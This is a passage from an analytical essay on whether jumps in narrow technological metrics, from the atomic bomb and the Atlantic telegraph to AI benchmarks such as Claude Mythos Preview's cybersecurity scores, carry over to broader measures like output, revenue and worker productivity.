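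The Survey did produce one broad series covering several dates, based on interviews with a cross-section of Japanese civilians. The share who thought that Japan would probably lose, or could not win, was about 2% in June 1944, 10% in December, 19% in March 1945, 46% in June and 68% just before the surrender. It rose by about 9 points a month from March to June and about 11 points a month after that, so the series shows no clear break at the atomic bombings. More than half of the people who had given up hope blamed other air attacks. However, the interviews relied on people's memories, and civilians did not decide when to surrender.

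Historians disagree about what moved Japan's leaders to surrender. In *Downfall* (1999), Richard Frank gives the atomic bombs a central role. In *Racing the Enemy* (2005), Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gives more weight to the Soviet Union's declaration of war on 8 August, two days after Hiroshima. The two shocks came in the same week, so a time series can't separate their effects. If Frank is right, the bombs abruptly changed a broad metric, the expected length of the war.

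Bargaining power is even harder to measure. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until August 1949, but that did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The Soviet Union might have gone further if the United States had not had the bomb. Nobody kept a record of bargaining power before 1945 that could be used to measure how much it changed.

The atomic bomb brought a jump in destruction per flight but not in damage per dollar. It is therefore a clear counterexample to the claim that an important jump shows up in every broader metric, though it is consistent with the claim that some broader metric jumps. This supports AI Impacts' argument only modestly, because an analyst in 1940 who had to choose one broad measure of progress in bombing would quite likely have chosen damage per dollar and seen nothing unusual in 1945.

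### The Atlantic telegraph

Before the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, news from New York took about nine days at best to reach London by steamship. The cable cut the time for a short message to hours. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures this as a jump of 2,085 years for a 140-character message. The cable failed within weeks, and the first lasting one, in 1866, counts as a second jump, of 1,335 years.

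The size of the first jump depends heavily on the length of the message. According to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), Queen Victoria's 98 words took 16 hours to send, and President Buchanan's 149-word reply took 10. In the time a ship needed to cross, the cable could send about 1,300 words at the Queen's rate or about 3,200 at Buchanan's. A longer document would arrive sooner by ship, so for long messages the jump was zero.

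The metric is also geographically narrow. Samuel Morse had sent a telegram from Washington to Baltimore in 1844, so messages on land could already travel much faster than a ship. The overall record for message speed, counting all routes, would not have changed in 1858.

Communication capacity seems to have grown smoothly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jump of more than ten years in the amount of information systems could carry multiplied by the distance they could carry it, from 1840 to 2015, or in the total capacity of Atlantic cables. But this is weak evidence about the telegraph. The first series begins in the telegraph's early years and the second in 1956, so neither includes a trend from when ships carried messages against which to compare the 1858 cable. The result for the longer series also depends on the curve used for the past trend.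 The arrival of optical fibre looks like a jump of 27 years if the trend is made of exponential stretches, and the jump disappears only if the trend's growth rate keeps rising.

There is much better evidence for the effect on trade. In *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, Steinwender (2018) collected daily cotton prices in New York and Liverpool for a year on each side of 28 July 1866, when the lasting cable opened. Cotton made up more than half of American exports. Merchants bought it in New York without knowing what British mills would pay by the time it arrived. On 30 September 1865, for example, demand in Liverpool surged, and the price rose by 12% within two days. Prices and exports in New York rose only after the news arrived there on 9 October.

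The transatlantic telegraph cable cut the average age of news from ten working days to little more than one. The average gap between cotton prices in New York and Liverpool fell by 35%, and its variance by 93%. Average daily exports from New York to Liverpool rose by 37%. Steinwender estimates the gain in efficiency at 8% of the value of American cotton exports. Merchants could now send cotton in the weeks when Britain most needed it, so about three quarters of the gain came from the fall in variance, which yearly averages would not show.

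The American Civil War ended only three months before the data begin, so recovery from the war might explain some of the change. Steinwender checked this using delays in news, which occurred when bad weather sometimes slowed the mail ships or the cable broke. Across the two years, each extra day of delay was associated with a variance about 23% higher. Slow ships had much the same effect as a broken cable, which recovery from the war would not easily explain.

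The *New York Evening Post* identified the relevant metric two days after the cable opened, when it wrote that the cable would "tend to equalize prices". This answers the worry that a defender of AI Impacts' argument can always pick a suitable broad metric after seeing the results. But the 35% fall doesn't quite prove a jump by AI Impacts' definition, because one year of earlier data is too little to show how many years of progress the fall represented.

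The gain shrinks quickly on broader metrics. If exports were about 5% of American output, and cotton was half of exports, then a gain worth 8% of cotton exports was about 0.2% of output. At 2% annual growth, that is five weeks of progress, whereas message speed jumped by 1,335 years of progress. Other traders gained too, so the total must be higher, but it would have to be a hundred times higher to make a ten-year jump in output.

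The 1866 cable therefore supports the claim that some broader metric changes abruptly and contradicts the claim that all of them do. The 1858 cable is evidence against judging a jump's importance by its size. Its jump in message speed was the larger of the two, but Steinwender notes that the cable was too slow for commerce, and a Boston newspaper asked whether it had been a hoax. This case fits AI Impacts' argument, since no broad metric changed in 1858 and the cable did not yet matter much.

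### The Great Eastern and the cotton gin

The Great Eastern, which laid the 1866 cable, was itself a jump in ship size. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* finds that the ship was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend for warships in both cargo capacity and weight.

The Great Eastern was much less extraordinary in length. It was not quite twice as long as the ships before it, which Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* estimates as a jump of about 40 years. The difference from the jump in volume more likely comes from the choice of comparison ships than from geometry. Sempere compared the Great Eastern with other civilian ships, while AI Impacts compared it with warships. A ship with six times the volume is only about 1.8 times as long, but past lengths would have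 grown more slowly than past volumes in the same proportion, so the jump in years should be equal.

The Great Eastern was unprofitable. Its owners expected $700,000 from its first voyage to America but got $120,000, against running costs of $72,000. AI Impacts reports that they owed $5,000 a day in interest, so the $48,000 surplus covered less than ten days of it. There was never enough traffic to Australia and the Far East to fill such a large ship, and it was slower than its rivals on the Atlantic. When it hit a rock, no dry dock in the United States was big enough to repair it. The owners ran it at a loss for years and then sold it.

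This case fits AI Impacts' argument well. One feature jumped by four centuries of progress, but the ability to make money didn't, and the ship mattered little as a ship. Nobody built one with a larger tonnage for more than forty years. The case also suggests that features jump so often because anyone with enough money can make one jump by giving up something else. The German army did this with the Paris Gun of 1918, which shot shells about 25 miles up when the previous record was around one mile. Grace notes that its shells were small, its barrel wore out quickly and it could hit nothing smaller than a city. Profit and other measures that subtract costs immediately reflect such trade-offs.

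Historians often credit Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 with transforming the American cotton industry, and even with helping to cause the Civil War. AI Impacts estimates that the machine put the amount of cotton one person could gin in a day only 10 to 25 years ahead of trend. It is unclear whether the cost of ginning fell suddenly. American cotton production grew at the same very fast rate before and after the gin, and people kept using other methods for at least sixty years.

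If Whitney's gin was as important as its reputation suggests, it is a counterexample, since no broad metric seems to have moved abruptly. But the smooth growth of cotton production is also a reason to doubt that reputation. Earlier inventors had been improving gins quickly, and without Whitney's machine, planters might have used somebody else's a few years later. Because of this circularity problem, counting the gin as a counterexample requires evidence of its importance that doesn't come from the cotton figures.

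### Penicillin

Such evidence exists for penicillin, because doctors and patients could see what it did. Treating syphilis was one of its main early uses, and AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* found no jumps of ten years or more in American syphilis deaths or cases. Deaths fell fastest around 1940, when they were about five years ahead of trend. That was two years before American factories had produced enough penicillin to treat ten people. A national campaign against syphilis had begun in 1938 and may explain part of the fall.

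Among syphilis patients who finished their treatment, penicillin cured about 85%, while the older drugs, based on arsenic and bismuth, cured more than 90%. But the older treatment took about a year and had serious toxic effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough of it. Penicillin treatment took about eight days, and nearly everyone finished it. So the share of all patients cured may have nearly quadrupled, from about 23% to about 85%.

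This case reverses the usual pattern, because the narrow metric, cures per completed treatment, didn't improve, while a broader one that also counts patients who gave up may have jumped. AI Impacts tentatively doubts that the overall burden of treatment fell abruptly relative to its trend, though this is a guess, since it had no figures for that burden. Its reason is that the trend was already so steep. In 1910 the first arsenic drug had replaced mercury, which killed many patients and may have done little good.

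Syphilis deaths are unlikely to show a sudden effect because they usually come years or decades after infection. Even a perfect cure given to every new patient would lower the death rate gradually. The number of cases responds sooner, but the data begin in 1941, only about three years before mass production of penicillin. Cases fell by around 80% in fifteen years, and the largest single change equaled four years of progress.

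Penicillin is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every broader metric jumps, and possibly to the weaker claim, though it is not a good counterexample to the latter because syphilis was only one of the diseases it treated. The first American patient had a streptococcal infection, and by the spring of 1944 factories had made 2.3 million doses for the invasion of Normandy. A fair test would use deaths from all the bacterial infections that penicillin can cure, or the survival of wounded soldiers.

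### Railways

Railways were more important to the economy than anything else in this section, and they show how much the answer depends on the metric. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated what the United States would have lost in 1890 if it had had to move its farm products by canal, river and wagon instead of by train. He put the extra cost at about 2.7% of national output, which surprised people who thought railways had made American growth possible.

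Fogel's method assumes that the same goods would have moved between roughly the same places without railways. In 2016 Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck used a different method. They calculated how cheaply each county could reach every other market, and used changes in the rail network to estimate what that access was worth to farmers. They found that American farmland would have lost about 60% of its value without railways, but that the yearly loss came to about 3.2% of national output, only a little more than Fogel's figure.

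A change that removes more than half the value of a country's farmland can thus reduce national output by less than two years of growth at 2% a year would add. That is the effect of the whole network, which Americans had taken sixty years to build. Spread over those years, it would have added about 0.05 percentage points to annual growth, too little to see on a chart of national output.

Railways show that a technology can be major without output ever jumping. They are still consistent with AI Impacts' argument, which is about importance at the time, because the first short lines of the 1830s made little difference to the national economy.

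The estimates of 2.7% and 3.2% may also be much too low. Both cover only agriculture, and both assume that markets already put labour and capital to their best use. Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg drop that assumption for manufacturing in *Growth Off the Rails* (2024). If a factory's output is worth more than the labour and materials it uses, a railway that lets the factory expand creates a gain that freight costs don't capture. Including such gains makes the railways' estimated contribution to output several times larger. Hulten's rule also assumes competitive markets, so a forecaster who multiplies an improvement by its share of spending could underestimate the gain in the same way.

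## Whether a jump on one AI benchmark appears on others

Unlike most past technologies, AI has many long series of measurements to compare, because developers and outside testers run each new model on dozens of benchmarks and publish most of the results. A jump on one benchmark can mean that a model has improved at nearly everything, or only at tasks like those in that benchmark. It can also result from how the benchmark turns answers into a score.

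### All-or-nothing scoring

Suppose every task in a benchmark has ten steps, and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each step right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes about 11% of the tasks ($0.8^{10}$). At 95% per step, it completes about 60% ($0.95^{10}$). On a benchmark that graded each step separately, the same improvement would raise the score from 80% to 95%.

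Both scores are correct. A company that wants to hand over the whole task cares about the rise from 11% to 60%, while one whose staff correct each step cares more about accuracy per step. But all-or-nothing scoring alone doesn't create a jump. If accuracy per step rises by 3 percentage points a year, the share of completed tasks goes from 11% to 16%, 22%, 31%, 43% and 60%, which is a steep rise but not a sudden one. It looks like a jump only to someone who tests one model at the start and another at the end, with none in between.

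*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the scoring rule affects current models' scores. Its benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants in a group correctly on four tries each, 16 tries in total, the same five averaged 86%.

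The same upgrade can look large or small depending on how the benchmark is scored. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the single-try score rose from 86% to 93%, while the score requiring all 16 of 16 answers to be correct rose from 50% to 74%. When only one of the 16 had to be correct, both models scored 100%.

Simple multiplication also gives the wrong answer when errors aren't independent. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on single tries. If its errors were independent, it would get all 16 of 16 tries right only about 70% of the time, but it did so 92% of the time. Most of its errors were on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong, so few fell on the others. A forecaster who knows only the single-try score can't work out how reliable a model is on long tasks.

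### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers first argued about this in connection with model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition and similar arithmetic. The score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), a jump that researchers could not have predicted from the smaller models' scores.

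Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, one of which gave credit only for an exactly correct answer. When they measured how far GPT-3's sums were from the right answers, performance improved smoothly with model size.

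This explains many of the reported cases, but probably not all. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks models did no better than random guessing until their general error in predicting text fell below a threshold. This happened even when the scoring gave partial credit.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, a 2025 paper by Rosie Zhao and colleagues, offers a third explanation. Training starts from random numbers, and on some tasks those numbers determine whether a model of a given size learns the method. Suppose the chance of learning it rises steadily from 10% to 60% as models grow. The average over many training runs then rises steadily too, but a developer who trains one model of each size sees a sudden success. Developers of the largest models can rarely afford to repeat a training run, so the jump is real for them even if the average would have risen smoothly.

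These findings are about model size, so they don't directly show a jump over time. If developers increase size slowly, a sharp threshold in size can take a year or two to cross. The findings also don't show whether several abilities cross their thresholds together, and a better scoring rule for any one task can't show that either.

### One general factor

If the same models tend to do well on most benchmarks, a single number for each model can summarise many of its scores. Statisticians call this number a general factor, as do psychologists when it summarises a person's results on different mental tests. All the studies below find a large general factor.

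Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks and found that one component accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used a more varied set of benchmarks and had to estimate many missing scores, found that one component accounted for only about half of the variation.

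The Epoch Capabilities Index treats the general factor as a scale on which both models and benchmarks have a place. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. If a model has capability $C$ and a benchmark has difficulty $D$ and steepness $\alpha$, the expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}.$$

They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average.

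The formula also shows how steady progress can look abrupt on one test. A model's score on a benchmark rises from 10% to 90% when its capability rises by $4.4/\alpha$ units. The best models had been gaining 0.55 units a year, so that takes eight years if $\alpha$ is 1 and one year if $\alpha$ is 8.

Something like this may have happened on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. According to The Decoder's report on Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10%, and Fable 5, released about half a year later, scored 88%. On the index, which Epoch AI scales so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, the two models are 12.5 points apart. The best models have recently gained 14 points a year, so this gap is less than eleven months of progress.

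Some of the variation in scores is specific to certain kinds of task. In Epoch AI's analysis, the second component mostly separates Claude models from other models. Claude models did better than their general level at operating a computer, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that the lead in software has lasted through most generations of Claude, while the gap in mathematics may be closing.

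A general factor makes it possible to predict one score from the others, but not very precisely. For each of four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, Zhu predicted scores from the average of the other eleven. This accounted for 77% of the variation, leaving a typical error of nearly half a standard deviation. Predictions from a single benchmark are much less precise. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs within a category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs across categories. If 0.73 were an ordinary correlation, knowing one score would reduce the typical error in predicting the other by only about a third.

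### Why correlated scores need not jump together

Two benchmarks can be highly correlated even when a jump on one doesn't appear on the other. In a hypothetical series of twenty models, each scores one point higher than the last on two tests. The eleventh also gains ten extra points on the first test, equal to ten models' worth of progress, and all later models keep them. The second test shows no jump. The rank correlation between the tests is still 1, because both put the models in the same order, and the Pearson correlation is 0.97.

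Benchmarks correlate largely because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to have higher correlations for this reason. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor.

A better test is whether a model that is ahead of its time on one benchmark is also ahead on others. Zhu comes close to this by removing the effect of release date from every score. The main factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks then falls from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of the fall is very uncertain, and its interval includes zero, but a large general factor seems to remain. However, that factor may mostly reflect companies releasing small, cheap models alongside their best ones, since a small model is behind on everything. The result therefore doesn't show that the best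 models pull ahead on all benchmarks at once.

Scores on different benchmarks may have become less correlated. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. This is barely evidence, because the first group had eight models and the second had four. Several of the benchmarks were also near their maximum by the later period, so the remaining differences in scores were mostly noise.

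The best recent test of whether jumps coincide came in September 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of AI progress. On three of them (the general index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), the best fit was a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before.

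The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, had neither a jump nor a speed-up. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had focused training on programming and mathematics, which are easy to check automatically, and hadn't trained models for conditions like these. It adds that WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest jump or speed-up could have gone unnoticed.

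According to Epoch AI, the record on the general index rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 136.6 with OpenAI's o1-mini in September. That is a jump of about ten months at 6 points a year, the rate for models without reasoning, or about two years at 3 points a year, the rate at which the record had risen since GPT-4. Both are well short of AI Impacts' ten-year cut-off.

Kelly and colleagues' exam is closer to an experiment, because the testers could reduce how much a single model reasoned. With less reasoning, the share of groups on which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gave 16 correct answers fell from 97.5% to 55.1% in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% in vision. So the same cause can produce a large change on one kind of task and little change on another, even within one model. Predicting whether a jump will carry over therefore requires knowing what caused it and whether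 the other tasks depend on the same thing.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. By DeepMind's ratings, AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken about 16 years instead of five, so it was a jump of about 11 years.

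More computing hardware explains at least two of those years, and ratings based on games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate gains. Christiano considered both problems and still put the jump at about ten years. He attributed the jump to how few people had been working on Go.

The natural broader metric is skill at board games in general. AlphaZero, announced later in 2017, used one learning method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. In a match of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. This is a lead of about 50 Elo points. Grace had earlier found that chess programs improved by around 50 points a year, so AlphaZero was roughly a year ahead. The comparison is rough because the programs ran on different hardware and strong players draw most of their games, which compresses the ratings. Still, much the same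 technique brought a jump of about ten years in Go but only about one in chess, where people had worked much harder on earlier programs.

AlphaZero might also have been a jump in the number of games that a single system could learn to play well. AI Impacts had heard this claim but not investigated it, and asked whether anyone had tried to improve that metric before. Researchers had held competitions in general game playing since 2005, but the programs received the rules only shortly before each match, so their results can't be compared with AlphaZero's.

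AlphaGo's success did not produce jumps outside games at the time. AlphaGo could only play Go. If the Epoch Capabilities Index had existed in 2016, AlphaGo could not have been placed on it meaningfully, and Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low even when they are very capable in their own field. This is consistent with AI Impacts' argument, since hardly anyone needed a better Go program. But reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own attempts, was central to AlphaGo and later to reasoning models, so the lack of immediate jumps elsewhere doesn't show that AlphaGo's methods were unimportant.

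### Claude Mythos Preview

Cybersecurity matters far more than Go, and Claude Mythos Preview is a general model, so its jump in cybersecurity was more likely than a jump in Go to appear on other benchmarks. The size of its lead in April 2026 depends heavily on the benchmark. In the table, the cybersecurity index is from Epoch AI, and the other estimates are from *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of public test results written about four weeks after the model was announced.

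| Measure | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 10 |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | 7 |
| SWE-bench Pro (fixing software) | 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), without web search | 1.2 |
| CyberGym (reproducing known software flaws) | about 0 |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | about 0 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (estimated) | 1 to 2 |

The ten-month lead is the least trustworthy. OpenAI had found that at least 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty, so a model that worked through the benchmark fairly would be unlikely to score above 84%. Mythos Preview scored 94%, most likely because it had seen some of the answers in training.

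The seven-month lead is much better supported. *How good is Mythos?* put the model less than a month ahead on cybersecurity, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but it relied on tests where both models were already near the top or few earlier models had scores. Epoch AI's review in June added newer, harder benchmarks. It also separated an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations. On the same index, GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of trend.

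Epoch AI's index mostly covers the ability to exploit known software flaws, and the jump in that skill doesn't clearly appear in practice in the closely related skill of finding unknown flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations may have just searched much harder. In curl, a widely used program that several other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, though Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and judged the seriousness of flaws better.

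All-or-nothing scoring explains some of the public impression. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports "continued improvement" on short challenges and "significant improvement" on simulated attacks with many steps. In one 32-step simulation, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 completed 28 steps in the best of its ten attempts, while Mythos Preview completed all 32 in three of its ten. If every step were equally hard and independent, a 90% success rate per step would give a 3% chance of finishing, and 96% would give about 27%. Mythos Preview's average number of completed steps was only slightly ahead of the trend.

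The general index hardly moved. Mythos Preview's lead of one to two months is uncertain, with a range from one month behind to more than four months ahead. A few weeks of that lead may come from dating Mythos Preview from its announcement and other models from their public release. In June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. It scored 162.5, compared with 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks earlier. At 14 points a year, the record should have risen by nearly 2 points in that time, so Fable 5 scored slightly lower than expected.

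Epoch AI's cybersecurity index includes many tests that its general index does not. The general index would therefore have jumped only if whatever made Mythos Preview better at exploiting flaws had also made it better at mathematics, coding and other tasks. On these figures, roughly a fifth of its cybersecurity lead carried over to the general index. This fraction is based on two rough estimates for one model, so it could easily be zero or a half.

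Anthropic's own version of the general index shows a larger lead. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, it shows about six months of progress in two months, most likely because Anthropic includes more coding and computer-operating tasks. So whether a general index jumps can depend on which tasks it includes, not only on which companies' models are in the trend.

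Neither a lead in months nor a number of points on a scale shows how much a gain matters. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that equal steps on a benchmark, the Elo scale or Epoch AI's index need not be equal steps in real ability.

### Researchers' incentives

Some forecasters argue that well-known benchmarks improve smoothly because many teams try to beat the record, and even a tiny improvement is worth publishing. This leaves little easy progress for one team to make all at once. These forecasters expect the same before AGI, since companies will be trying hard for small gains in whatever general ability they are aiming at. But if somebody finds a simple, powerful idea that everyone has overlooked, every benchmark that depends on it may jump.

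Incentives can also make progress look more abrupt to the public than it was. A company may keep improving a model privately and release it only when the gain is impressive. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cybersecurity, so they saw the public's single jump happen in at least two steps.

Benchmark builders also distort scores by choosing questions that current models fail. For Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several models got wrong at least once in four tries. Some of those failures must have been bad luck, so the same models would probably do somewhat better if tested again. This selection partly explains a new model's high score on a recent benchmark.

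Incentives may even explain much of the general factor. Epoch AI's post on "Claudiness" describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve each ability. Past benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

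In the deep world, one ability lies behind all the scores, so a breakthrough in it should appear on most benchmarks at once. In the contingent world, developers have been investing in each ability separately, so a breakthrough in one should not carry over to the others. The post's author takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, and the lack of a speed-up on WeirdML V2 also supports it. But language models trained on ordinary web text had earlier overtaken specialised programs on many language tasks at once, as we would expect in the deep world.

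A test of something unusual that no developer had trained for would help decide between them, but outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. If progress is contingent, an ability that nobody was testing could also jump without changing scores on any existing benchmark.

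## From AI capability to work, revenue and profit

Benchmark tasks are narrower than the work people pay for. AI Impacts' argument is about much broader quantities, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. A jump on a benchmark has to carry over to finished projects, workers' productivity and company accounts before it can affect national income, and it can shrink at each step.

### Tests on whole projects

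Software benchmarks usually count a task as solved when the AI's code passes a set of automatic tests. To check how much of that code people would use, METR asked four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes enter an open-source project, to review 296 changes written by five AI models. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for their strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the same projects had adopted.

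Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write them to check for one particular solution rather than any that works. But this seems to have mattered little here. When the maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests for 27 tasks, they found acceptable work on only one of those tasks.

Even with a gap like this, a jump in scores could carry over to usable work, which could improve just as fast from a lower level. But between mid-2024 and September 2025, the share of tasks with an acceptable change rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores. METR treats this as weak evidence, and the difference largely disappears among models that held the record on release. The models also had just one attempt, whereas a human programmer would revise the work after the maintainer's comments.

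GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI published in September 2025, is closer to paid work. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, won or tied about 12% of the time. The figure was 39% for GPT-5 and 48% for Claude Opus 4.1, both released in August 2025, and 71% for GPT-5.2, released that December.

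GPT-5.2 was about 14 months ahead of a straight-line trend through OpenAI's two earlier models, and about six months ahead of one through the best models from any company. A line through two models is weak evidence of a trend, so GPT-5.2's result could be a small jump or the start of faster progress.

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, gives a very different picture of the same period. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had done for clients, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half had taken more than 11 hours. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best AI agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

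The difference between 48% and 2.5% is partly because many of the freelance projects require drawings, video or 3D models, at which AI was weak, and partly because judging was all-or-nothing. An animation with one corrupted file is worthless to the client even if the rest is good. When judges compared one agent's work with another's, newer agents did steadily better, although they still failed nearly all the projects. An acceptance rate this close to zero can't show whether progress is smooth. The result is also more than a year old, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do.

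More recent tests still find that AI does better on work a computer can check than on work that needs judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added to its measurements in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, on these tasks, models designed new tests of AI that METR's staff considered useless, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers in another project also rejected research papers produced by AI agents, and they see a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of work.

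*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tries to measure this gap from data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research. It estimates the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. The length implied by benchmark scores is 33 times the length on real work at OpenAI, and 41 times at Google.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if task length doubles every four months, real research work is about 20 months behind the benchmarks. If that delay stayed constant, a jump in the benchmarks would still appear in full in research work, 20 months later. But Naam also finds that between June and October 2026, task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the benchmarks implied. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. However, four months is a short period, and the ratio depends on an uncertain conversion from general benchmark scores to task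 length.

### Trials of AI assistance

Productivity depends on more than success on separate tasks, because it also includes the time people spend explaining tasks to the AI and checking and repairing its work. Randomised trials can measure productivity directly. In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI. The developers took about 20% longer with AI, though they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

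METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes its results as unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial probably lost the people who gained most from AI. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50. When developers ran several AI agents at once, METR couldn't properly measure how long each task took.

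In the second trial, developers who had also been in the first took about 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less. The returning developers had taken 20% more time with AI in the first trial, so their speed with AI relative to without it rose by a factor of nearly 1.5. Over the same months, the length of task that AI could complete roughly tripled. This fits a pass-through well below 100%, but the intervals are wide, and two trials can't show whether the improvement was a jump.

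Other trials found gains earlier. Zheyuan Cui and colleagues combined three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. Each gave a randomly chosen group an AI tool that suggests code, and that group completed about 26% more coding tasks. The developers in these experiments were less experienced on average than METR's, and the researchers counted finished pieces of code without measuring their value to the company.

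*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 companies, in which randomly chosen workers received an AI assistant. Those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week, but the researchers detected no change in the amount or kind of work people did. Workers can answer email faster on their own, but they need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting or move a task to another department.

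Scientists report something similar. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is moving from early stages of research to testing and checking.

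Someone who works 45 hours a week and saves seven can do the old work in 38 hours, which leaves time for at most 18% more work. If all the saved time goes into thinking of hypotheses and the laboratory is already full, the number of tested hypotheses doesn't rise. A longer backlog can still be useful, since it lets scientists choose better experiments. But the time savings are the scientists' own estimates, and METR's first trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI saves them time.

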